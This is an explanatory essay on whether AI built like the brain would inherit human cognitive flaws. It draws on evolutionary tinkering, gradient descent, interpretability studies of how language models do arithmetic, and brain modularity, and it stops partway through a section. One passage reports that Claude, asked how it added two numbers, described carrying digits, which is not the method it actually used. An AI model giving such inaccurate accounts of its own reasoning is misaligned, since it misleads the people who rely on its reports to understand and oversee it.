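# Would an AI with a human-like architecture share human cognitive shortcomings?

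## What is claimed, and what counts as a human-like architecture?

A person who looks up a phone number and starts to dial can forget the last digits before dialing them. Psychologists attribute this to working memory, the small store that holds information in use during a task. Its contents fade, and new items push out old ones. The designer of an artificial intelligence (AI) also has to give the system a place to hold information while it works. The designer must decide how large that place should be and whether its contents should fade, and need not copy human working memory in either respect.

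Most designers have not settled on a human-like architecture. Large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next word of a text. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe the models' short-term memory for the words already read as near-perfect. A model can retrieve a particular word from many pages earlier. Oh and Linzen consider superhuman prediction harmless, even welcome, in many applications. But they would like the models they use to study how people read to forget more, because a model that forgets so little predicts the text better than human readers do.

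The phone number example is one case of a wider question, whether an AI with a human-like architecture would share human cognitive shortcomings. A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind: its parts, how they connect, and how they store information, process it and learn. It includes the size of the store in which a person holds a carried digit during a sum, but not what the person has learned, such as the multiplication table.

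### The argument in steps

The usual reason for answering no starts from how the brain came about. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Kluge*, describes the human mind as a clumsy, cobbled-together contraption, and connects that with unreliable eyewitness testimony, throwing good money after bad, and voting against one's own interests. A kluge, in this use, is a clumsy solution that works and that evolution kept because it could only modify what already existed. Spelled out, the argument runs:

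1. Evolution assembled the human brain piecemeal.
2. Many human cognitive shortcomings result from that history.
3. Programmers who design an AI are free of that history.
4. Programmers would not choose to copy faults.
5. So an AI need not share human shortcomings.

The conclusion is only that the AI "need not" share human shortcomings. Concluding that it "will not" share them would require a further premise, that nothing else causes the same shortcomings. There may well be other causes, such as training on text that people wrote. Premise 2 also covers only "many" shortcomings. If some shortcomings come from a shortage of time or data that any thinking system would face, a programmer's freedom from evolutionary history would not prevent them.

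Premise 4, which looks like the safest, assumes that programmers can tell a fault from a working part and can leave out the fault without losing the working part. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* criticizes Marcus for passing over this debate in the case of limited memory, which may be a kluge or a necessary element of learning. Some programmers also want the faults. Oh and Linzen do, for example, but they want to explain human readers, an aim that an engineer building a product would rarely share.

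The conclusion weakens as a design comes closer to the brain. A program written from scratch has a human-like memory limit only if the programmer decides to add one, whereas a copy of a brain already has the limit, and the programmer has to find it and decide to remove it. The argument therefore cannot have one answer for all AI, and "human-like" needs a scale.

### What counts as a shortcoming

A cognitive shortcoming can be a limit on capacity, a systematic error or a failure of motivation.

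Working memory is the standard example of a limit on capacity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says it holds no more than four or five chunks, in a passage that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A chunk is a group of items that the mind treats as one, which is how people can hold a phone number in mind.

Anchoring is a systematic error in which the first figure a person hears pulls their later estimates towards it, even when the figure is irrelevant. It is systematic because it shifts estimates in one direction, so averaging many people's guesses does not cancel it.

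Procrastination is a failure of motivation: the person knows what to do, is able to do it, and puts it off.

The distinction matters because fixing one kind of shortcoming can leave the others in place. Extra memory would help a mind that forgets digits, but not one that procrastinates. A design could also inherit only one kind, so a machine might anchor on irrelevant numbers but never get bored.

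### Who has made the claim

The fullest statement comes from Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), which surveys what a mind running on a computer could do better than a human. Sotala considers two kinds of digital mind. An upload is a once-human mind that now runs as software. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) may instead rest on principles from computer science and have little or no resemblance to human psychology. In a section on human handicaps, Sotala writes that an upload would start out with human biases and could try to edit them away, whereas an AGI "might never have the biases in the first place".

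Sotala traces human biases to several causes, not all of which fit premise 2. Some biases are rules of thumb that rest on assumptions that no longer hold, or that do as well as possible with the brain's limited computing power. For example, people asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. This shortcut often works but fails when there are reasons the company cannot keep up its pace. Other biases come from treating every mind as a human mind, because human minds were the only ones our ancestors had to predict. Still others may have helped people socially, since a person who sincerely overrates their own chances may find it easier to win allies.

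None of these need result from poor construction. A belief that wins allies is useful to the person who holds it, even if it is false. An AI without that social past would have no use for the belief, so premise 3 still has some force, but the brain's piecemeal assembly does not explain the error. The shortcuts raise a different difficulty. Sotala cites a finding by Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people who score higher on general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, of having known it all along), and he infers that limited computation causes at least some human errors. Such a correlation between people is weak evidence about causes. If the inference is right, though, an AI would avoid these errors by having more computing power, and a programmer's clean slate alone would not be enough.

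On motivation, Sotala lists procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout. He takes from Carl Shulman two remedies for uploads. An operator could save a copy of the upload while it was rested and keen, delete the running version when it tired, and start again from the saved copy. Or someone could edit the brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. Only the editing would remove the fault rather than work around it. Sotala adds that an AGI might not need boredom built into it at all. In a commentary on his paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the writer admits to giving up on new skills through distraction, a short attention span and weakness of will, and sees no need for AIs to face the same obstacles.

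Sotala makes nearly all of this conditional on minds being easy enough to understand and modify. Builders can deliberately design an AGI that way. An upload may be much harder to modify, particularly if uploading arrives before neuroscientists understand the brain. He also leaves open whether general intelligence has a compact theory behind it or is closer to a collection of special tricks, in which case programmers might end up building a patchwork of their own.

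Bostrom's list of ten advantages for digital minds covers some of the same points and gives more numbers. Five concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at some two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. A computer can have far more elements than the brain, which has somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons, and it can store more. It is also more reliable and doesn't tire after a few hours' work. The other five concern software. Digital minds are easier to edit, to copy, to unite behind one goal and to update by swapping memories, and their makers can add new modules, which are parts of a mind specialised for one kind of information or computation. Bostrom suggests that people have such modules for vision and language but must rely on "clunky general-purpose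 cognition" for engineering or business strategy.

Only part of this list bears on shortcomings. A perfect emulation of an ordinary human brain could be sped up and copied, but it might still have human biases such as anchoring. Storage, freedom from fatigue, editing and new modules would remove human limits, though some of these depend on how closely the system resembles a brain. Bostrom notes that first-generation emulations could not swap high-level memories, because direct transfer needs a standard format. He also warns against comparing human working memory directly with computer RAM. He predicts that better hardware will make larger working memories possible in a range of designs, but he did not test any of them.

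In an essay written after *Kluge*, Marcus argues that AI "definitely should not aspire to replicate the human mind in every detail". The details he would leave out include shaky memory, weak self-control, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring, which together cover all three kinds of shortcoming. He would rather have machines supplement people where they are weak, as calculators, spreadsheets and databases already do. But he thinks engineers can probably build better machines if they first study human minds, including their weaknesses. His advice to copy the mind selectively assumes that its strengths can be copied without its weaknesses.

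### How close to the brain?

The designs range from a neuron-level copy of the human brain to systems whose makers gave little consideration to how the brain works. Four levels are enough to describe this range.

At the near end is whole brain emulation, software that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it does. Nobody has built one for a human being. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the procedure as scanning a brain's structure and constructing a software model from the scan. They distinguish emulation from simulation, and the distinction can be put exactly. Suppose a system has a state x(t) at time t, receives inputs I, and follows the rules

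x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f carries the state forward one step and g turns the state into output O. A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, from a closely matching start. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. A simulation matches the original from outside. An emulation also goes through the same internal steps.

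Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would match its original indefinitely. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. They also say the builders would need to understand only the brain's components and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, not the whole brain. A team could in principle succeed without knowing why the brain works or which of its features are faults.

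Models of human cognition built from psychological theories of memory, attention or learning are one step further out, and they leave out most of the biology. MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory from the 1980s, is a modest example. It simulates how people judge whether they have met an item before, and how often. The builders of such a model want it to make human errors, since a theory of human memory that left out forgetting would be a poor one, so Premise 4 does not apply to them.

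The next group is systems that borrow selected brain mechanisms to improve performance. Sandberg and Bostrom expect even partial results from brain research to be useful in this way, for instance in pattern recognition. The designer picks a mechanism because it does something well, and may not know what other effects it has.

The architectures least like the brain are trained networks designed with little attempt to resemble it. Most current language models use the Transformer, a network design that represents each word by a weighted average over the words before it. It bears some resemblance to the brain because artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells. But it can directly access thousands or even millions of earlier words, which human working memory cannot do.

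Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, treat these steps as a continuum from functional models, which match only what a mind does, to structural models, which are also constrained by how it does it. They doubt that anyone can reach the structural end, and quote Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener's 1945 remark that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." Any model that isn't an exact copy leaves something out, which helps a designer who wants to avoid human faults, provided the model leaves out what causes them.

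### Architecture, training data and behaviour

The scale and the premises of the argument both concern how human-like an AI's architecture is. Behaviour is the easiest thing to observe in an AI, but it can be human-like for reasons other than architecture.

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in 2025, shows that an AI can behave like people without having a human-like architecture. Zimmer (2025) reports in the *New York Times* that the team trained a model from Meta to reproduce more than ten million responses that over 60,000 volunteers had given in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur then did well at predicting responses it had not seen. When the researchers replaced the spaceship in a treasure-hunting game with a flying carpet, it used the same strategy as before, as people had. On logic questions outside its training, it tended to fail where people fail.

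Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues then gave Centaur something close to the phone number test. According to Science (2025), as quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), the model could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. The figure comes from a news story, but one would expect a Transformer to recall more than people do, because it keeps its input without decay. Training on human choices had changed what the model tended to answer but not its memory. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes the model more generally as free of "the most basic mechanistic constraints of human cognition".

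Da Pelo and colleagues gave other language models a description of how the two-step task, a standard decision experiment, works, without training them on it. Those models matched human choices nearly as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. If systems can achieve this match in such different ways, the match is weak evidence of how any of them works internally. Da Pelo and colleagues call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level performance the "ascription fallacy".

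Training data can also vary while the architecture stays the same. Two human readers share an architecture, but only the one who has learned where Elvis Presley was born will expect the word "Tupelo" at the end of a sentence about his birthplace. Oh and Linzen, who give this example, also describe networks that have an artificial architecture but train on a human-sized amount of text. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. In the yearly BabyLM Challenge, teams train models on 100 million words or fewer, and the models still learn a good deal of grammar. It is unknown whether training on less text also makes their memory more human. Oh and Linzen suspect that changing the data alone will not be enough, so they also recommend work on recurrent networks, a different architecture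 that must compress everything it has read into a representation of fixed size and is therefore more likely to lose some of it.

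## Why does evolution build patchwork minds, and does AI training avoid it?

The argument for an AI without human failings is that evolution assembled the brain piecemeal, while programmers can start afresh. Biologists have a good explanation of why evolution produces patchworks, but it is less clear that AI developers escape the same process, because nobody wrote most of what goes on inside a current AI system.

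### Tinkering

In the best-known version of this explanation, *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer who makes a workable object from whatever he finds around him, such as string, bits of wood and old cardboard. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and machines made for the job, and a good engineer's product comes close to the best that the technology of the day allows. Natural selection has no plan and no purpose-made parts, so it makes new organs from old ones.

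Jacob takes the lung as an example, following the biologist Ernst Mayr. Some freshwater fish lived in stagnant pools with too little oxygen, so they swallowed air and absorbed oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Fish with a larger absorbing surface took in more oxygen, so selection favoured pouches in the wall, and over many generations the pouches grew into lungs. Each stage had to help the fish that had it, because selection could not favour a useless structure for what it might later become.

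Evolution modifies what a lineage already has, so two lineages facing the same problem tend to arrive at different solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both evolved eyes with lenses, and the two kinds of eye work in almost the same way. But the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in octopuses and away from it in vertebrates.

Jacob's last example is the human brain. In his account, evolution added a neocortex, which controls intellectual activity, to an older structure that still controls emotions and bodily functions, and never fully coordinated the two. He likens the result to an old horse cart with a jet engine. The split between an emotional old brain and an intellectual new one comes from the neurobiologist Paul MacLean, and the comparison holds only to the extent that his scheme is right. Researchers disagree about how far the brain divides into separate inborn parts. The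 lung is better evidence for tinkering because it does not depend on a theory of how the brain divides its work.

According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, Darwin had already compared evolution to a tinkerer to describe how it proceeds, and Jacob connected the comparison with the imperfections of the result. These are separate claims, since a lung that began as a piece of oesophagus may be an excellent lung. To show that tinkering causes shortcomings, one has to show that reusing old materials made the result worse.

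Marcus makes that further claim about the mind in *Kluge* (2008). He argues that evolution tends to favour genes with immediate benefits over genes with long-term ones, so quick fixes accumulate. Critics dispute his account of some shortcomings, but the mechanism behind his general thesis does not depend on any one case.

### Path dependence

That mechanism is path dependence. A design depends on the order in which earlier changes happened, and this can put better designs out of reach. As an invented example, suppose two genes affect some part of the brain, each with an old version (a or b) and a new version (A or B). Fitness is the average number of offspring, relative to animals with the present design, ab.

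| Design | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.95 |
| aB | 0.96 |
| AB | 1.20 |

AB is by far the best design, but reaching it from ab takes two changes, and either change alone is harmful. Animals with only A leave 95 offspring for every 100 left by ab animals, so after 50 generations their numbers relative to ab fall to about 8% of the starting level (0.95^50). For animals with only B, the figure is 13%. Selection on single changes therefore keeps the population at ab. An engineer with the same table would make both changes at once, without having to build Ab or aB first.

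Now suppose the population starts at Ab, perhaps because A was useful in an earlier climate. A single mutation from b to B produces the best design, raising fitness from 0.95 to 1.20. Mutating from A back to a also helps, but raises fitness only to 1.00. Two populations in the same place, with the same possible mutations, could therefore end up with different designs because their ancestors lived under different conditions.

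A population can sometimes cross this barrier. In a small population, chance strongly affects which animals leave offspring. This effect, called genetic drift, can make a mildly harmful mutation common. If A becomes common by drift, B only has to arise in one of the many animals that carry A.

Both mutations can also occur in the same birth. If each occurs independently once in a million births, both occur together once in a trillion. It is more likely that the second mutation arises in an animal that already carries the first. Selection takes time to remove a harmful mutation, so a large population always contains a few carriers. With a 5% handicap, there would be about 20 carriers of A per million animals (the mutation rate divided by the handicap), and there would be about 25 carriers of B. AB then arises roughly once in 22 billion births. That would take about 220,000 generations in a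 species with 100,000 births per generation, but might happen quickly in a large colony of bacteria. Designs that need three or four harmful steps in a row are far harder to reach.

### Yudkowsky on evolution and design

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) applies this reasoning to minds. He writes that evolution "never refactors its code". Programmers refactor a program by reorganising its code without changing what the program does, usually to make later changes easier. Evolution, he argues, is far more likely to find a thousand separate improvements than two changes that are helpful together but harmful separately.

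His main illustration is the genetic code. Cells read DNA in groups of three bases, called codons. The 64 codons specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are synonyms. One of the spare codons could in principle stand for a twenty-first amino acid, which would widen the range of proteins a body can make. But existing genes already use that codon with its old meaning. Changing its meaning would alter proteins throughout the body unless millions of other mutations simultaneously replaced the codon with a synonym, an edit that a programmer can make with find-and-replace.

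Yudkowsky calls coordinated change impossible for evolution, which is slightly too strong. He allows exceptions when the changes can come one at a time or when one mutation has several effects. The genetic code has also changed in some places, such as human mitochondria, which have very few genes of their own and read some codons differently from the rest of the cell. This exception fits his explanation, because a change to the code does less damage when fewer genes depend on it.

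Sexual reproduction makes a complex design harder to assemble because it shuffles genes in every generation. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five independent genes, each present in 20% of the population. The chance that one animal has all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so the genes cannot spread as a set. Each gene has to be useful enough on its own to become common before selection can favour another gene that relies on it.

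Yudkowsky argues that most of the brain's evolution took place before any of our ancestors could deliberate, or reason their way to a decision. Deliberation grew out of older systems for perception, emotion and instinct, so it had to work with them from the start. Those systems evolved without it and have had little time to adjust. He puts the history of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, which he thinks is enough for selection to strengthen or weaken existing tendencies, but hardly enough for it to build complex new machinery.

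People who decide to do their taxes, for instance, cannot turn down the boredom that follows. They can think about their own thoughts but cannot observe how a memory forms or how their attention moves. Yudkowsky also suspects that abstract thought uses sensory circuits partly because they were already there, whereas an engineer might have built a separate system.

Yudkowsky infers this poor fit from population genetics rather than measuring it. His inference makes it likely that some older systems serve deliberation badly, but we can't tell from it which human shortcomings result. Boredom, for example, might be a useful signal to stop doing something unrewarding, and a designed mind might need such a signal too.

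Yudkowsky thinks evolved brains probably have several advantages over AI on the hardware that was foreseeable when he wrote. One is raw computing power, though he was comparing brains with the supercomputers of 2002, and that comparison is now dated. Another is that neurons have built-in support for operations such as recognising and completing patterns, which a computer might need a lot of computation to simulate. Evolution has probably optimised the simpler levels of the brain more than a programming team of reasonable size could. He also calls human minds "proven software", though he adds that old software is not necessarily good.

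He therefore expects the brain to contain a huge number of small, effective optimisations and some flaws in its overall plan. A programmer who tidied up the plan might also remove the optimisations. His example is the part of the brain that recognises faces. Evidence from brain damage suggests that people also need it to acquire very fine visual expertise of other kinds, even though it looks like a special-purpose device that an early AI could do without.

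### Does anyone design an AI?

Yudkowsky pictured programmers who plan the parts of a mind together. He thought using evolution on a computer to produce some of the parts would be a modest help at best, and asked why anyone trying to build an intelligence would "use unintelligent design-and-test."

Most AI developers have since handed much of the work to an automatic procedure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that such models learn their own strategies from large amounts of data rather than being programmed directly by people. Their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

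Engineers still design the architecture. They decide how many layers a network has, how the layers connect and how much earlier text the network can use. They also choose the training data and what counts as an error. But the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, come from gradient descent. In each step, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error L. It works out how L would change if each weight w moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

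new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this many times. Like evolution, it improves a design by small local steps, and what it can reach depends on where it starts.

One difference is how much changes at once. A mutation usually alters one gene at random, whereas a step of gradient descent can adjust every weight together. One might expect this to solve the problem of AB, where two changes have to come together, but it does not do so by itself. Let x measure how far a design has moved from a to A, and y how far it has moved from b to B, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplest formula that fills in the values between the four designs is

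F(x, y) = 1 − 0.05x − 0.04y + 0.29xy

At ab, where x and y are both 0, the slope is −0.05 in the direction of A and −0.04 in the direction of B. A procedure that follows the slope uphill will therefore stay at ab, even if it can change x and y together. On the straight line from ab to AB, fitness drops to about 0.993 before returning to 1.00 at 31% of the way along. An engineer who knows that AB is better can cross that dip, but AB's advantage can't be inferred from the slope at ab. If the procedure starts at x = y = 0.2, both slopes are positive and lead up to AB.

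A real network has billions of weights, so training may find a way around a dip that would block it if there were only two. Each training step also uses only a sample of the data, which adds random noise that can carry the network across a small dip, much as genetic drift can carry a population. For both reasons, training is probably less likely to get stuck, but it still can't plan ahead as an engineer can.

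Gradient descent also gets much more detailed feedback than natural selection does. Selection acts on whole animals, through whether they survive and reproduce, and Yudkowsky points out that the limited selection in each generation is spread across all the genes that vary. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. But these corrections depend only on training examples, just as selection depends only on conditions that past generations met, so neither process builds a part because it will be needed later.

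AI developers have the most freedom when they move from one model to the next. Evolution rarely replaces a basic plan. Yudkowsky notes that the genes that lay out the forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain have recognisable counterparts in the developing head of a fruit fly. Engineers can discard an architecture entirely and train a different one from random weights, which lets them jump from ab to AB without the steps in between. Developers of language models did this when they moved from recurrent networks to Transformers. They lose part of this freedom when they save money by training an old model further, since the new version starts from whatever the old one had learned. Even a new architecture has to get its weights from training.

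### How trained networks add

If training proceeds by local steps, trained networks may contain patchworks too. Arithmetic is a good place to look, because we can compare a network's method with the clean one children learn, which is to add the ones, carry if necessary, and then add the tens.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for a method like this in four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find out which parts of the network affected the answer, they replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different problem. In Meta's Llama3-8B, a few components copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the problem. The answer emerges in the second half of the network, where about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) are enough to produce it.

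Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One responds when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, or when both numbers are the same. None of them carries out the subtraction. Each makes some answers slightly more likely, and their combined effect usually makes the correct one, 158, the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type.

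They also tested whether the model needs these neurons. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by 29% on average on problems that fit the pattern, from a starting point of 95%, and fell less on other problems. The drop was partial because several types of heuristic contribute to each answer, and the remaining ones could often still produce it.

The bag of heuristics also fails differently from a pupil who forgets to carry. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. A shortage of applicable heuristics therefore doesn't explain the errors.

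Nikankin and colleagues studied how the heuristics arise by examining snapshots from the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's performance in the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and the final set developed gradually from there. No other method preceded or replaced them. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied too heavily on simple strategies it learned early, which would be path dependence in a trained network. They did not test this by training a model without the early heuristics, so it is unclear whether the model could have learned a better method.

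Anthropic's researchers found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe how the model adds 36 and 59. Along one route it estimates that the sum is near 92. Along another it uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together the two results pick out 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, a human method that it had learned to explain but not to use.

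Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern as Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that it has neurons for the last digit of a sum and for its tens digit, and others for features such as whether the sum is odd or even. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) offers evidence that networks also learn addition in a different order from people. The researchers tracked errors in the units, tens, hundreds and thousands while small Transformers learned to add. The non-human order persisted when they enlarged the network from about 10 million weights to 100 million. It also persisted when they started from a model already trained on a broad range of text, so these networks did not simply pick up the human method from human text.

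### One algorithm or many rules?

Some later evidence makes the patchwork look more orderly. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as bare sums, word problems and Python code. Each model used a core of the same neurons for all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the core neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected most of the wrong answers, including over 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The heuristics are evidently more general than a stock of memorised sums.

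The same is true in Claude. The feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in academic citations, where the model can work out the year from the volume number and the year the journal began.

Other researchers think there is a single algorithm. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark find that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix with a "Clock" algorithm. Queloz and Beckmann describe a related 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and later converts this to the second month, February. An engineer would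 consider this a sensible reuse of one component.

The two views may be closer than they appear, because neurons that each look like a partial rule can together amount to a general method. The 28 neurons represent a number by its position on several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even, and the position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to such patterns and counted them as heuristics. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described a similar split, in which some parts of a network estimate the size of the answer while others work out properties such as whether it is even.

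The experiments may not settle which description is right. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) explains models' comparisons of measurements as a weighted combination of simple cues, but cautions that its methods do not uniquely identify the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of heuristic by patterns people can recognise, which might not be the patterns that matter most to how the network works.

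Training can sometimes replace a clumsy solution with a better one. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. At first the network seemed only to memorise its examples. With further training, it became able to solve problems it had never seen, and a compact circuit replaced the memorised answers. This resembles the refactoring that Yudkowsky says evolution never does. But it happened in a small network with one simple task, and the snapshots of Pythia-6.9B showed no such replacement.

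Queloz and Beckmann conclude that language models in general contain many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability. In one of the studies they draw on, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an early language model, twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task on its own. They found several such sets, with little overlap. A programmer would seldom write the same function several times in different ways. But this duplication is not always a shortcoming, because when researchers suppress one component, others may take over its work.

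All of these models are small or old by 2026 standards, and in most of the experiments they had to answer immediately, without writing out their steps. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied read a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that reads each digit separately might learn something closer to the method taught in school. Gradient descent can evidently produce patchworks, but a more capable system might contain a cleaner solution.

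### What programmers are free of

Programmers do not have to build on what evolution left in the brain. A network that starts from random weights has no emotional system left over from earlier mammals, and no stage of its training had to keep an animal alive. It therefore has no inherited reason to become bored by tedious work such as a tax return. At least this part of Yudkowsky's contrast applies to trained networks as well as written programs.

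But programmers only partly design an AI. They choose the architecture and can give the system as much memory as their hardware allows. Like breeders, they decide what to reward but don't directly choose what the network learns. The argument assumed that programmers would not choose to copy human faults. This helps most with limits on capacity, which depend heavily on the architecture, and much less with systematic errors in the weights, because no programmer chose the weights. Some of those errors will be ones that no person would make, as when a model gets a subtraction wrong even though many of its rules apply. Others could still resemble human errors if the training data or the task leads a network to the same shortcut.

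## How modular is the brain, and how much of it is built in?

Jacob's comparison of the brain to a horse cart with a jet engine holds only if the brain has separate parts and evolution, rather than experience, gave each part its job. Researchers dispute both points. The origin of the parts matters more to an AI programmer than their number. A programmer can leave out a part that evolution built in, but a habit that every person learns may reappear in any system that learns from similar experience.

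### What counts as a module

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. They still look unequal after a viewer measures them and learns that they are equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), explained cases like this by proposing that the mind contains modules. Fodor's modules each take one kind of input, work quickly and automatically, and cannot use knowledge held elsewhere in the mind. He called this last property informational encapsulation. His full list also included simple outputs, a fixed place in the brain, and typical patterns of development and breakdown, but he later treated specialisation and encapsulation as the essential features.

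Fodor called perception and other low-level processes modular, but denied that reasoning is. Someone deciding whether to trust a stranger may need to draw on anything they know, which a closed module could not do.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides extended the idea of modules to the whole mind. They defined a module by the problem it evolved to solve, and described the mind as a crowded zoo of programs for different problems, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett describes a looser sense that biologists use, in which modules are partly separable components. Two components may be separable in how they work but not in how they develop or evolve. A module can also contain smaller modules, so a system for recognising objects might contain mechanisms for faces, places, bodies and words.

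Evidence for one kind of module is therefore not automatically evidence for another. Damage to part of the temporal lobe can leave a person unable to recognise objects by sight but still able to describe them in detail. This shows that the region is specialised, but not that it is closed to other knowledge or that its specialisation is innate. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* mentions a visual area that researchers associate with letters. Writing is only a few thousand years old, so natural selection is unlikely to have built a region for reading. If that area is specialised for letters, it must have become so through learning.

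### Modular does not mean badly assembled

A brain with many modules may sound like a patchwork, but engineers divide systems into modules on purpose. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, calls a system modular if its parts have strong connections within them and weak connections between them. Engineers can then replace one part with a better version, remove it or reuse it elsewhere without redesigning everything else. Many AI systems have this form. A function called a router looks at the input x and selects which modules should run, and another function combines their outputs:

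f(x) = g(r(x))

Here r is the router and g does the combining. Some large language models work this way, with a router that sends each piece of text to a few of many "expert" sub-networks.

Modules also make evolution easier. The genetic code is hard to change because so much depends on it, but a change confined to one module disturbs little else. Suppose a mutation improves vision but also affects ten other functions, each with a 10% chance of harm. It has a 35% chance of harming none of them (0.9^10). If it affects only one other function, the chance is 90%. Vision can then improve without requiring a mutation that happens to suit many other functions.

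An encapsulated visual module can't use what the viewer knows, so it keeps producing an illusion even after the viewer has recognized it as one. But a module that used everything the viewer knew would be slow, and might make them see what they expected instead of what was there. An engineer who needed a fast response might accept the occasional illusion.

Salatiello also supports modular AI with the No Free Lunch theorem, which he takes to mean that no single set of built-in assumptions suits every problem. This argument is weaker because the theorem averages over all possible problems, including many that no animal or machine will meet. It therefore doesn't show how well one general method could do on the problems that actually occur.

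So if evolution assembled the brain badly, we would expect to find the flaws mainly where its parts connect. Jacob's own complaint concerned one such connection, and finding more modules would not strengthen it.

### Why modules arise

Simulations suggest that specialised parts arise for more general reasons than an accident of history. Salatiello cites work by Kashtan and Alon (2005), who found that networks evolving under changing goals became modular when the goals kept the same sub-problems. Suppose an animal eats fruit that is both red and round in one season, and fruit that is either red or round in the next. It has to detect redness and roundness in both seasons, and only the rule for combining them changes. An animal with separate detectors can adapt by changing the rule, while one whose detectors and rule are tangled together may have to change all of them.

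Clune and colleagues (2013) found that modules can evolve even when the goal stays the same, provided that selection also favours having fewer connections. Fewer connections help an animal because its brain has to grow each one and supply it with energy. Forty neurons that all connect to each other need 780 links (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Four groups of ten, with every neuron connected to the others in its group, need 180, plus a few links between groups. If the task divides into four nearly independent sub-tasks, the animal can do without more than three-quarters of the connections and lose little performance.

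Both explanations depend on a task that has parts. They also suggest that processes other than evolution can produce modules, since an AI system may face tasks with shared sub-problems too. The pressure to limit connections carries over less directly, because extra connections need not count against a simulated network in training unless its designers add a penalty for them.

### One learning method for the whole cortex

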